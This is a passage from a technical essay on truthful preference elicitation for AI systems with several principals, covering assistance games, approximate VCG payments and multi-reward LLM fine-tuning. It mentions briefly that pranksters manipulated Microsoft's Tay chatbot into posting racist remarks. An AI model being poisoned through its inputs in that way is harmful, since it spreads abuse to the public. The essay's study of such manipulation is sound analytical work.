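|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 19 | 21.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 6.25 |
| 18 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 17 | 20.5 | 0.25 | 9 | 12.25 |
| 16 | 20 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

If A is on holiday while the robot is learning, she can leave her dial at 16 and get exactly 20 degrees in the shared office. If she spends one week in her own office and one in the shared office, her total loss is 4 with an honest setting of 20, 3.25 with a setting of 19 and 5 with a setting of 18. She still lies, but by one degree instead of four. If she spends two weeks in her own office for every week in the shared one, a setting of 19 gives her a loss of 2 + 2.25 = 4.25, so she does best by telling the truth.

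The last column shows what A would pay for a week under VCG if the robot asked for temperatures. Without her it would choose 24, so she pays an amount equal to B's loss from the change. In the shared office alone, her discomfort and payment total 4 + 4 = 8 if she tells the truth and 8.5 if she claims 19, and larger lies raise the total further. VCG therefore makes her honest even if she never sits in a cold room. The payment matches the harm to B, whereas the discomfort in A's own office is unrelated to that harm and may be too weak to stop a very harmful lie.

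Demonstrations that are uncomfortable to fake have two advantages, though. An honest A pays nothing, whereas under VCG she pays 4. Nobody has to convert comfort into money either, because A weighs her own discomfort in one room against her own comfort in another, so being rich doesn't help her lie. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) uses a VCG-style mechanism for people who rate language models, so it needs a way to charge them and suggests taxes or personalised payments.

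Lies like A's are easy to compute. In a second paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) studied robots that match the average features of the demonstrations they see. A liar multiplies the result she wants by the number of people, subtracts what the others have shown, and demonstrates something as close to the answer as she can. For A, the answer is 2 × 20 − 24 = 16. The calculation takes polynomial time, so a designer can't rely on its difficulty to prevent lying.

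The July paper had already tested such lies in a simulated 5-by-6 grid, with paths of 40 steps. One simulated person valued the three features at 0.9, 1 and 0. She did best by following her own best path when the other person valued only the first feature, but a misleading path served her better when the other valued only the third. In the December simulation, she became honest once her own path counted more than about 100 times as much as the robot's, and total welfare then rose considerably. Both simulations used computed best responses, so they can't show how often real people would bother to lie.

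### The collegial condition

In December, Fickinger and colleagues described person $i$ as choosing a demonstration $a_i$ to maximise

$$\beta\, v_i(a_i) + v_i(x),$$

where $x$ is what the robot does after seeing everyone's demonstrations, and $\beta$ is how much the direct results of the demonstration count relative to the robot's action. In the office example, $\beta$ is the number of weeks A spends alone for each week she shares. They call a mechanism collegial if people get a large enough part of their reward through their own actions, which means that $\beta$ is large enough.

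Let $M$ be the most that the robot's action can be worth to anybody, with 0 as the least, and let $\gamma$ be the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best. The theorem is that if

$$\beta > \frac{M}{\gamma},$$

everybody does best by demonstrating their favourite option, whatever the others do. A misleading demonstration loses at least $\beta\gamma$, and the most it can gain is $M$. If all values are whole numbers, the gap is at least 1 and the condition becomes $\beta > M$.

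The argument doesn't depend on how the robot uses the demonstrations, so it covers every rule, including bad ones. It therefore requires a larger $\beta$ than most rules need. A's utility varies by 16 across the settings of her dial, and her second-best setting gives her 1 less than her best, so the theorem guarantees her honesty only when $\beta$ is above 16. With a robot that takes averages, 1.75 is enough. The higher threshold also covers a robot that might jump from 24 degrees to 20 because A turned her dial by one.

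This doesn't contradict the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem or Gibbard's 1978 version for lotteries. Both apply to people who care only about what the rule chooses. Here people also care about what they do while demonstrating, and a worse demonstration always lowers their utility, other things equal, just as a higher payment does under VCG.

The published condition needs two corrections. First, it defines $M$ as the most a person can earn in a single step, but a robot that acts for many steps can be worth many times that, so $M$ has to cover the robot's whole run and $\gamma$ has to be a gap between whole demonstrations. Second, the condition has to account for ties. Someone who likes two options equally loses nothing in the demonstration itself by choosing either one, and which one serves her better may depend on what the others do. She will never demonstrate an option she likes less, but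 she may have no single best demonstration.

Near-ties matter more in practice. If A's dial moved smoothly, no value of $\beta$ would make her perfectly honest, because a very small lie has almost no downside for her. Her best lie is $4/(4\beta + 1)$ degrees, which is 0.44 at $\beta = 2$ and 0.1 at $\beta = 10$. The robot's setting moves by half of that, which nobody in the shared office would notice. But in a vote, A can change the result by switching between two options she likes almost equally.

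Even there, a modest $\beta$ prevents many lies. Take three voters and three options, with ties broken at random. One voter has utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, all three options tie and her expected utility is 1/3. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4. But if she also has to live with the option she votes for, with $\beta = 1$, switching loses her 0.1 and gains her only 0.07. In general, she lies at $\beta = 0$ if her second choice is worth more than 1/3, but at $\beta = 1$ only if it exceeds 1/3 by more than her first choice exceeds it. According to the December paper, this reduces the share of utility functions that can make a voter lie from 1/3 to 1/9. The July paper gave a reduction of only 1/9, which is incorrect.

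### Honest choices reveal only favourites

In the office, the robot could work out A's whole utility function from one setting because it knew the shape of her costs, which it usually won't know. Suppose two people have utilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6) for three options. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person will ever demonstrate it. In July, Fickinger and colleagues proved that a robot which watches and then commits to an option loses nothing if it serves one fully rational person. With several people, its losses in some cases keep growing in proportion to time. So collegiality can give a designer honest demonstrations without giving the robot enough information to maximise the sum. VCG avoids this problem because people report their whole utility functions.

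They proposed two methods for sharing control. In the simpler one, each person controls the robot for $T$ turns. The robot records the option each person chose most often, then picks the option that the most people favour. To make it record the wrong favourite, a person must spend at least half of her turns on worse options. If no option is worth more than $C$ to anyone, and everyone's favourite beats their next best by more than $\epsilon$, each person does best by acting honestly once $T > 2C/\epsilon$. With values up to 1 and a gap of 0.1, this requires more than 20 turns per person.

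The other method is meant to learn everyone's full ranking. The robot hands control to each person once per round, for as many rounds as there are options, and carries out a choice only if that person hasn't made it before. Because people would rather have good things sooner, they choose their options in order from best to worst. An option gets one point from each person who picks it in the first round, half a point in the second, a third in the third, and so on. After the last round, the robot draws an option with probability proportional to its points. It may also stop after any round and choose completely at random, which happens half the time overall. The draw gives nobody a reason to reorder their list, because swapping two options only moves probability from one to the other.

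The group loses welfare under this method. The best possible total can exceed the robot's expected total by a factor of order $\sqrt{M \log M}$, where $M$ is now the number of options. For 100 options, that factor is about 21, up to a constant. The method also does poorly in the three-option example. The middle option is the best compromise, but it is the least likely to win because it gets 1 point and the others get 1.33 each. The expected total is 0.66, compared with 0.8 for the middle option.

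### How much can the robot do?

The collegial condition encourages honesty, but it also limits the robot's influence. If the robot is going to run the shared office for five years, A must first spend ten years in her own to reach $\beta = 2$, unless she cares much less about later years. The robot does nothing for the group during that time. The paperclip robot is even further from meeting the condition, because it makes 90 items where the human makes 2. People mostly want robots that can do far more than they can themselves, and with those robots a person gives up little in a demonstration to have a large effect on what the robot does. The result applies much better to a helper that does a little extra work alongside people than to a powerful system that learns for an hour and then takes over.

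A high $\beta$ also discourages useful teaching. The human who made one paperclip and one staple gave up 0.02 to gain 4.1. If her own two items counted for more than 205 times as much as the robot's output, she would make two staples, and the robot would misjudge her preferences. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) models a similar case in recommendation systems. A user ignores some films she would enjoy so that the system won't send her too many like them, and both she and the platform end up better off. Any loss attached to misleading demonstrations would fall on her as well as on a liar.

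People must also know what they want. The bandit apprentice game assumes that they aren't experimenting. If A has never worked at 18 degrees and tries it for a week, the robot will take 18 as her ideal. Even when there is only one person, noisy choices can make deception worthwhile. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes someone who knows that she would pick the worse option if the robot left the decision to her. Her best message gives the robot a false estimate so that it won't leave the decision to her.

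*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that users will mostly pick what they like rather than try to influence what a system learns, with exceptions such as fans who inflate an artist's ratings. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, found more attempts to influence the system than that. They analysed 657 people who used a custom music player that played songs at random. Participants told that the system mainly tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it tracked listening time. Those who expected personal recommendations also behaved differently from those who thought the study was about the general public's taste. Nearly half reported steering their recommendations in everyday life, and some ignored songs they liked. So people will accept a small loss to shape what a system learns. However,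 they were shaping their own recommendations, and the experiment didn't test whether they would mislead a system when doing so harmed someone else.

### Other costs of lying

The penalty for lying can come from something other than the option itself. In 2016, pranksters took less than a day to teach Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, to post racist remarks. In their December paper, Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences. That is probably true, but the penalty then depends on what employers and coworkers think. It would also silence people whose sincere views are unpopular, whereas a cold office bothers only people who dislike the cold.

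*Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) considers people's dislike of lying. If a mechanism asks people to state their type outright, a false answer is a lie, and some people will avoid it even when it would benefit them. If the same choices have neutral labels, nobody has to lie, and that restraint disappears. A thermostat setting is closer to a neutral label, so a robot that also asked A for her ideal temperature might get some extra honesty from her without another incentive, though not if she doesn't mind lying. When nothing discourages misreporting, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that with $k$ raters, a truthful rule can fall short of the best result by at least $(k-1)/k$ in the worst case.

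Two later advances in assistance games still involve only one person, who shares a reward with the robot. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with around ten in earlier work. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the human's preferences change from round to round and gives learning methods for both players. Over many rounds, these methods earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. If several people shared such a robot, the collegial bound would still hold, because it applies to any rule the robot follows. However, the proof that VCG is truthful would no longer apply, because it requires the robot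 to find the exact maximum.

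## VCG with estimated values and imperfect optimisation

VCG's proof of truthfulness fails if the AI doesn't find the outcome with the highest total utility, but people can gain only a little by lying if the AI's choice is close to that maximum. Any real AI will fall short to some extent. It has to estimate its principals' utilities from a limited number of answers or choices. It also can't check every outcome when there are many, and a plan with 30 yes-or-no decisions already has about a billion versions. Approximate VCG means charging VCG payments anyway, with estimated utilities or an imperfect search.

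### How much a lie can gain

Suppose that when person $i$ reports honestly, the AI's estimate $\tilde v_i$ is within $\delta$ of the truth at every outcome. Write $S(x)$ for everyone else's estimated total at $x$, and $h_i$ for the pivot term, which is what the others could have had without $i$. As in the original proof, $i$ ends up with $v_i(x) + S(x) - h_i$. The AI's search returns $\tilde x$ if $i$ is honest, and a lie would make it return $y$ instead. If neither $S$ nor $h_i$ depends on $i$'s report, the lie gains

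$$\big[v_i(y) + S(y)\big] - \big[v_i(\tilde x) + S(\tilde x)\big].$$

Replacing $v_i$ with the AI's estimate changes each bracket by at most $\delta$. The brackets then contain the estimated welfare of the two outcomes. If the search always comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best estimated welfare, $y$ can't beat $\tilde x$ by more than $\varepsilon$, so

$$\text{gain from lying} \le \varepsilon + 2\delta.$$

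The AI's mistakes about other people don't appear in this bound and give $i$ no reason to lie. They can still lower welfare, by up to $\varepsilon + 2n\delta$ if the AI misjudges each of the $n$ people by $\delta$.

Take the three holidays again, with honest totals of 11 for X, 13 for Y and 12 for Z. Suppose the AI knows everyone's reported values exactly but optimises imperfectly. It starts at Z and moves to the best alternative only if that raises the total by more than 1. With honest reports it stays at Z, so $\varepsilon$ is 1 and A gets nothing. If A claims that Y is worth 7 to her instead of 6, Y's total rises to 14 and the AI moves. She pays 5 for a holiday worth 6, so she gains 1, the same amount of welfare that the search had missed. B and C would each gain 1 from the same move, because VCG payments make each person's utility rise one for one with the total.

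Estimation errors can have the same effect even when the search is perfect. If the AI's estimates for A are 0.6 too low at Y and 0.6 too high at Z, the totals become 12.4 for Y and 12.6 for Z, so the AI books Z. A can again gain 1 by exaggerating, which is within the bound of 1.2.

The condition that $S$ doesn't depend on $i$'s report is easy to violate by accident. Many learning systems fit one model to everybody, so one person's answers affect the estimates for another. Suppose the AI assumes that friends have similar tastes, and A's enthusiasm for X leads it to raise its estimate of B's value for X from 0 to 3. The price of X to A falls from 11 to 8, X wins, and she ends with 2 instead of 1. The AI searched perfectly and had A's own values right, so $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ were both zero. To make the bound hold, a designer has to estimate each person's utility from that person's data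 alone, which means asking everyone more questions.

The pivot term must also be out of the person's control. Nisan and Ronen (2011) give an example in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, in which three bidders value an item at \$2 million, \$1.7 million and \$1 million. A faulty auction sells it to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. If the losers pay nothing, the top bidder can bid just under \$1.7 million, win, and pay \$1 million. She gains \$1 million, although her lie raises total welfare by only \$0.3 million. With a fixed pivot term of \$1.7 million, she would have gained \$0.3 million. When she underbids in the faulty auction, the middle bidder has a reason to bid lower still, and the item may end up with the person who values it least. A lie that raises total welfare when one person tells it can therefore lower it substantially when several people lie.

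### Searching a fixed list

Nisan and Ronen studied which imperfect searches keep VCG exactly truthful in combinatorial auctions, where a seller has many items and each bidder may value a set of them differently from the sum of the items' separate values. Finding the best allocation is NP-complete, and so is guaranteeing a total value within a factor of about the square root of the number of items, so designers use imperfect searches. Nisan and Ronen proved that VCG payments are truthful with such a search only if it always finds the exact best outcome among all those it can return, apart from cases with exact ties.

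The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a truthful mechanism returns $x$ for some set of bidders although it could have returned a better outcome, $y$. Then there is another set of bidders for whom it does return $y$. Change these bidders one at a time into people who care overwhelmingly about getting their share of $y$. The outcome must stay $y$ at each step, because otherwise a bidder could gain by lying. Now change them one at a time into the original bidders. The outcome must again stay $y$, so the mechanism returns $y$ for the original bidders, which contradicts the assumption that it returns $x$.

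The theorem suggests a repair in which the AI chooses a list of outcomes before anyone reports, finds the best outcome on it exactly, and computes the pivot terms over the same list. This is ordinary VCG with fewer options, so it is truthful. If the list contains only X and Z, the AI compares 11 with 12 and books Z. A still loses by lying to get X, as she did under ordinary VCG, and the lie that worked on the lazy search no longer helps her because no report of hers can produce Y. An AI that writes the list after hearing from the principals doesn't get this protection, because they can then lie to influence the list.

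Fixing the list lowers the group's total value by 1 unit here, but the loss could be far larger. If all three people valued Y at 100, the AI would still send them to X or Z. Nisan and Ronen show that every truthful shortcut of this kind for combinatorial auctions has the same fault, in that it sometimes fails to give an item to the only bidder who wants it. One such rule gives everything to whoever values the whole collection most. It guarantees only $1/n$ of the best total, or one divided by the number of items if that is larger.

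The result is worse for problems in which people bear costs, such as sending a film through a network of privately owned links. If costs have no upper limit, a truthful VCG rule that isn't always optimal can be arbitrarily far from optimal. Suppose the rule picks a suboptimal route, and the cost of every link outside the best route then rises, one owner at a time. Truthfulness prevents the rule from switching to the best route, so it keeps choosing suboptimal routes as their cost rises without limit.

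Both theorems extend to affine maximisers, but Nisan and Ronen left open whether they hold for bounded values or randomised searches. The theorems also concern only exact truthfulness. A designer who can keep $\varepsilon$ small may reasonably prefer an imperfect search over all outcomes to a perfect search over a short, fixed list, since nobody can gain much by exploiting the imperfect search and the AI can still find an outcome that everyone likes. The case for a fixed list is stronger when the designer can't tell how far the search falls short, which is common with hard problems.

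### Appeals, and people who would rather stay out

Under approximate VCG, a person gains from lying only if the lie leads the search to an outcome with a higher total, counting their own true values and the others' reports. Nisan and Ronen therefore also proposed letting each person attach an appeal, a small program that suggests a different input for the search. The AI runs the search on the reports and on every suggested input, scores all the results using the reports, and picks the best. For example, A can report 6 for Y and add "also try it with 7". The first run returns Z, the second returns Y, and the AI chooses Y because its total is 13 and Z's is 12. A gets everything the lie would have given her, without the risk that lying leads to a worse outcome.

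This "second chance" mechanism isn't strictly truthful, because someone who knew what the others' appeals would do might still gain by lying. Nisan and Ronen proved the weaker result that a person who has studied only the search algorithm, and has enough computing time for the appeal, knows of no situation in which lying would be better. They stressed that nobody had yet tested the method. It would be hard for an ordinary user, who would have to find a flaw in the AI's planning and write a program to exploit it.

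A poor search can also make someone regret taking part. In the lazy search above, if C stayed out, the AI would move to Y, which is worth 11 to A and B together and 2 to C, and C would pay nothing. When C takes part, the AI chooses Z, which is worth 4 to A and B together and 8 to C. C then pays 11 − 4 = 7 and ends with 1 instead of 2. By the same reasoning as before, taking part can leave a person at most $\varepsilon + 2\delta$ worse off than staying out.

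Nisan and Ronen's remedy is to run $n$ extra searches, one for each person with that person's values set to the lowest possible, and keep the outcome that scores best on everyone's reports. In the example, leaving out A gives Z, leaving out B gives X, and leaving out C gives Y. The AI scores all three and books Y, so C no longer loses by taking part.

### Learning costs from comparisons

So far $\delta$ has been an assumption. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, derive it for people who can't put a number on their costs but can say which of two options they prefer. Their example is an electricity grid that needs households to change when they heat or cool their rooms. Most people could compare two evenings with the heating turned down, even though few could put a price on either.

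The method assumes that a person's cost is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as the square of the energy given up in each room, with unknown weights. The planner asks each person to make $K$ comparisons, which it chooses using D-optimal design so that the answers narrow down the weights as much as possible. It then estimates each person's weights from that person's answers alone, choosing the weights that make those answers most likely. Finally, it picks the allocation with the lowest estimated total cost and calculates VCG payments from the same estimates.

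To get from choices to amounts, the planner relies on people's inconsistency. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers option $a$ to option $b$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(a) - u(b))}}.$$

In this model, A, who prefers Y to Z by 6, would choose Z about once in 400 comparisons. If she preferred Y by 9, she would choose Z about once in 8,000. A few dozen questions about Y and Z aren't enough to distinguish these cases, so the planner infers the size of a large gap mostly from choices between options closer in value and from the assumption that the same features determine all the choices.

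A more serious difficulty is that people who answer consistently look like people with strong preferences. If A answers more consistently than the model expects, the planner may estimate her values as 20, 12 and 0. The AI then books X and charges her 11, so she ends with −1. Landolt and colleagues assume that each person's consistency is known. When it isn't, they suggest asking people to choose between two payments for the same allocation. Everyone prefers more money, so the rate of wrong answers shows how consistent a person is. Money therefore sets the common scale, as it does in ordinary VCG.

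The main theorem bounds the error $e_K$ in the estimated difference between any two allocations. Up to logarithmic factors, and with high probability,

$$e_K \approx \frac{d}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

A person can gain at most $e_K$ by lying instead of being honest, and an honest person loses at most $e_K$ by taking part. If all $N$ people are honest, the total cost exceeds the minimum by at most about $N e_K$. This is the general bound with $\varepsilon = 0$, meaning a perfect search, and $e_K$ in place of $2\delta$. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. The number of possible allocations doesn't matter, which is a large advantage over asking about each one, but that advantage depends on the chosen features capturing what people care about.

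The guarantee about taking part requires a correction to the published payment formula, which pays person $i$ the lowest possible cost to the others minus their cost at the chosen allocation. Suppose two identical households must give up 15 units of energy between them, and giving up $a$ units costs a household $0.3a^2$. They split it equally, at a cost of 16.9 each. If one household did nothing, the other's cost would be 67.5, so each should receive 67.5 − 16.9 = 50.6. But the published formula takes the minimum over all feasible allocations, including the one where household $i$ gives up all 15 units and the other's cost is zero. It would therefore charge each household 16.9 on top of its discomfort. The proof relies on the planner being able to leave $i$ out, so the minimum should cover only allocations that do so. The truthfulness result holds either way, because neither minimum depends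 on $i$'s answers.

Landolt and colleagues tested the method on simulated households that each had 15 possible allocations and together had to give up 15 kilowatt-hours. One household answered as if its cost weights were higher or lower than their true values, which were between 0.1 and 0.5. The table gives the largest gain across runs after 1,000 comparisons, in the same dollars as the simulated costs. Under pay-as-bid, the planner pays each household its estimated cost.

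| Shift in cost weights | Gain under pay-as-bid | Gain under VCG |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

VCG payments cut the gain from the best of these lies from 0.22 to 0.03. With honest answers, the excess cost to the group fell at about the predicted rate as the number of questions grew. But the test included only these four lies, and a household that worked out its best lie might have gained more. The number of questions is also a problem, because 1,000 comparisons at ten seconds each would take a person nearly three hours. Developers who train language models on comparisons usually spread the questions over many people and fit a shared model, which breaks the condition that one person's answers must not affect another's estimate.

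### Learning values by trying things

Some people can't compare two options until they have tried them. Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, consider customers of a shared computing service who discover what a service level is worth only by using it. In every round the AI chooses an outcome and charges the customers, who then report how much value they got. Their experiences vary randomly around a fixed average, so the AI needs many rounds to estimate anyone's values. Customers can also lie in every round, and might accept early losses to get better treatment later.

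Their algorithm alternates between two phases. In the first, everyone tries every service level at least once and pays nothing. In the second, the AI repeatedly chooses what looks best and charges VCG prices. The second phase gets longer each time because the estimates improve. Over $T$ rounds, the most a person can gain in total by lying grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. The gain per round therefore shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

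This guarantee holds whatever the others do, provided that the AI learns only from the free trials. If it also learns from the paid rounds, the bound becomes about $n$ times larger and holds only if the other people report in a steady way. This is again because of the condition on $S$. A's report today affects which outcome the AI chooses tomorrow, which affects what it learns about B and C and therefore what it later charges A. In the free trials the schedule is fixed, so her reports can't affect what the AI learns about anyone else.

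Kandasamy and colleagues also prove that, even when everyone is honest, no algorithm can avoid the $T^{2/3}$ rate if it must get welfare, people's utilities and the seller's revenue all close to those of true VCG. Ordinary learning problems of this type allow a rate of $\sqrt{T}$, but VCG prices require extra knowledge. To charge B for the holiday, the AI must know that A and C would do best at X without B. The AI would have no other reason to book X while B is in the group, and each trip there to find out lowers the group's welfare by 2 units.

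The guarantees become useful only after many rounds. Kandasamy and colleagues simulated ten bidders competing for one item over 3,000 rounds, with average values between 0.2 and 0.9. Their bound on a bidder's gain from lying is over 6,000 units in this case, which is more than anyone could get from 3,000 rounds. The bound doesn't rule anything out until roughly 50,000 rounds. The real gains are probably much smaller, but the simulation didn't measure them because it included only honest bidders. Learning from every round did better on all the measures plotted, so a designer has to give up some performance for the stronger protection against lying.

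People also risk being overcharged while the estimates are poor. The AI can set prices in their favour, but it may then have to pay some of them. People who already know their values can avoid most of these problems by stating them at the start. If the AI learns only from the free trials, honesty is exactly optimal for these people, and if prices are also set in their favour, they never lose by taking part.

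Landolt and colleagues use the same alternating schedule for repeated decisions and get the same $T^{2/3}$ rate using only comparisons. Their method suits people who can judge an option from its description, and it needs far fewer questions when there are many options. When people have to experience an option before judging it, Kandasamy's method is more suitable, but only if it is practical for the AI to let everyone try every option.

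### What changes with a million principals

With more people, each one is less likely to affect the outcome. Suppose the AI has two options and A values X at $g$ more than Y. The others' preferences vary independently with a standard deviation of $s$ and don't lean either way on average. Their combined margin is then roughly normal with a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{n}$. A changes the outcome only if the others prefer Y by less than $g$, which has a probability of about

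$$\frac{g}{s\sqrt{2\pi n}}.$$

When she does change it, VCG charges her the others' margin, which averages half of $g$. The results below assume that $g$ and $s$ are both £100.

| People | Chance that A changes the outcome | Expected benefit to A of reporting honestly under VCG | Expected gain from doubling her claim without payments | Expected loss under VCG from misjudging $g$ by £50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
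| 100 | 4% | £2 | £4 | 50p |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 20p | 40p | 5p |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 2p | 4p | 0.5p |

These figures are for an evenly divided population. If 10,000 people prefer Y by an average of £10 each, A will almost never change the result.

Even with a large population, the designer needs either payments or a cap on what people can claim. The fourth column seems to suggest otherwise, but it assumes that A can only double her claim. Among a million people the combined margin has a standard deviation of £100,000. If nothing stops A from claiming that X is worth £200,000 more to her than Y, she gets her way about 98% of the time. A cap would limit this, but it ignores the difference between someone who cares a lot and someone who cares enormously.

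The last column quantifies Clarke's worry that people have little reason to work out their own values. In a population of a million, each person has half a penny at stake, which doesn't justify even a few seconds of thought. One person's carelessness does little harm, because under VCG their expected loss is also the group's. Random errors mostly cancel in a large sum, but the danger is that errors add up when many people make the same mistake, perhaps because they all saw the same misleading description. VCG gives nobody a reason to correct these shared errors, because it measures other people's interests by their reports. A designer could instead run VCG among a random sample of 100 people. Each would then have the stakes in the first row, though the sample's average preference would typically differ from the population's by about £10 per person.

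A large population also makes an imperfect search more harmful. Suppose a million people get an average of £500 each, and the AI's search comes within 1% of the best total. Then $\varepsilon$ is about £5 million. If the search does better when it leaves A out, the AI will charge her for the difference, which could be millions of pounds for a decision in which she has £100 at stake. Estimation errors don't cause this when the search is exact, because the same estimates go into both totals. Nisan and Ronen's remedy also prevents it, but would require a million extra searches. For a large group, a fixed list that the AI can search perfectly is more practical.

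### How much people need to communicate

More people also have more to communicate. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies $N$ agents, some human and some AI, who exchange messages about $M$ objectives. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents start with different information and beliefs, and they finish when, for every objective, any two of them expect nearly the same score. "Nearly" means within $\epsilon$, with high probability. (This $\epsilon$ measures disagreement and has nothing to do with the AI's search.) Nayebi proves that in the worst case they need to exchange at least on the order of

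$$M N^2 \log(1/\epsilon)$$

bits, even if they are honest, perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of agents quadruples this, and doubling the number of objectives doubles it. Nayebi concludes that trying to encode all human values is intractable and that developers should agree on a small set.

Nayebi's bound doesn't apply directly to VCG, because VCG doesn't require people to agree. A can still think X is the best holiday while C prefers Z, and each only has to send the AI a report. If there are $m$ outcomes and the AI needs values between 0 and 1 to within $\delta$, the reports take about $nm\log_2(1/\delta)$ bits, which grows with $n$, not $n^2$. For a million people and 100 outcomes, with values to the nearest hundredth, that is under 100 megabytes. The bound is also for the worst case, so it doesn't show that a typical group would need so many messages.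 Its model also leaves out people who misreport to get their way.

The number of outcomes limits VCG more directly. In a combinatorial auction with 20 items, each bidder has over a million possible sets to value. Landolt and colleagues avoid this problem by learning $d$ weights for each person. A fixed list also avoids it, but leaves most outcomes out.

Nayebi's result is relevant if people have to agree on something before they can report their values. They might need to agree on what each outcome would be like, or on the standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have an assistant follow. The result is also relevant when A's value for Y depends on something that only B knows, because A then needs B's information to report her value accurately.

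## Training one language model on many reward functions, with payments

A shared assistant books one holiday, but a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question, and training changes those probabilities. The usual way to make a model behave as people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's judgements of answers, fit a reward model that predicts how much people would like an answer, and train the language model to produce answers that score well. When parties who share a language model want different things from it, each can supply its own reward model. The developer must then decide how to combine the reward models and what to charge.

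*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies a form of VCG to this problem. The parties are groups, such as a company's departments or a city's hospitals, that share core values but want the model to focus on slightly different things. Training a separate model for each group would cost too much, so a provider trains one model for all of them, using the reward model $r_i$ and number of members $w_i$ that each group $i$ reports.

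### The objective and the drift penalty

Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the trained model gives answer $x$, and $\pi_0(x)$ the same probability for the base model, before this training. A member of group $i$ values the trained model at its expected reward, $V_i(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\, r_i(x)$. The provider looks for the model with the highest value of

$$W(\pi) = \sum_i w_i V_i(\pi) - D(\pi, \pi_0).$$

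The last term is a drift penalty, which grows as the model's answers move away from those of the base model. Developers also use one in ordinary RLHF, because a model trained only to score well can lose abilities. In the terms of Roberts' theorem, this objective is an affine maximiser. The group sizes are the weights, and the penalty subtracts an amount that depends on the model chosen but not on what the groups report.

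The most common penalty is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$. The best model then has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda} \sum_i w_i r_i(x)\Big).$$

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that rises with the answer's total reward. If $\lambda$ is tiny, the model almost always gives the answer with the highest total reward, and if $\lambda$ is huge, the model barely changes.

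To calculate group $i$'s payment, write $W_{-i}$ for the objective without that group's value but with the penalty still in it, and $\pi^{-i}$ for the model the provider would have trained without the group. The group pays

$$p_i = W_{-i}(\pi^{-i}) - W_{-i}(\pi^*).$$

Each group's payment is the loss it causes to everyone else, including any extra drift, so even a group with no rivals pays for the drift it causes.

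Suppose A, B and C share a model that recommends holidays. They have the same values as before and one member each, and $\lambda = 2$. The base model recommends X, Y and Z equally often.

| | X | Y | Z | Value to A | A pays | A ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without A | 0.4% | 7.6% | 92.1% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A is honest | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 4.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| A claims X is worth 13 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 6.9 | 5.2 | 1.7 |

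The lie gets A a model that she likes better, but it raises her payment by more than it raises her value. The proof is the same as for ordinary VCG. Sun and colleagues also prove that payments are never negative and that an honest group never pays more than its value for the model.

Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by exaggerating. With a drift penalty, every exaggeration moves some probability towards the answers the liar prefers, whereas a small exaggeration often changed nothing when the AI had to pick a single holiday. Assuming the trained model still gives every answer some probability, Sun and colleagues prove that a group whose rewards differ between answers and are all above zero can always gain by lying, whatever the others report. A group whose lowest reward is already zero can't lie by lowering it, but they show that some other lie is very likely to help.

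### What the payments assume about money

Sun and colleagues prove a counterpart to Green and Laffont's limit on VCG payments. For the KL penalty and a similar one based on squared differences, the provider can adjust a group's charge only by an amount that the group's own report can't affect. They suggest that groups share the cost of training through these payments, but the payments depend on how much the groups' wishes conflict and how far they move the model, which have little to do with the price of computing. A fixed fee would keep reports honest, but the provider couldn't guarantee that every group would still be better off.

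The scheme also needs an exchange rate between reward and money. Sun and colleagues scale every reward model so that either its rewards add up to 1 or its highest reward is 1. A group can therefore gain more weight only by reporting more members. Suppose the provider charges £1 per unit of reward, but each of a group's three members would pay £2. The group then does best by reporting six members. So the payments make groups report their size honestly only if all members value a unit of reward at the same sum of money. Otherwise, a group's reported size reflects how much its members would pay in total.

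### Noisy reward models and extra training runs

A provider never has a group's exact preferences. If the reward model it uses is within $\epsilon$ of the reported one at every possible answer, Sun and colleagues prove that group $i$ can gain at most

$$2 w_i \epsilon$$

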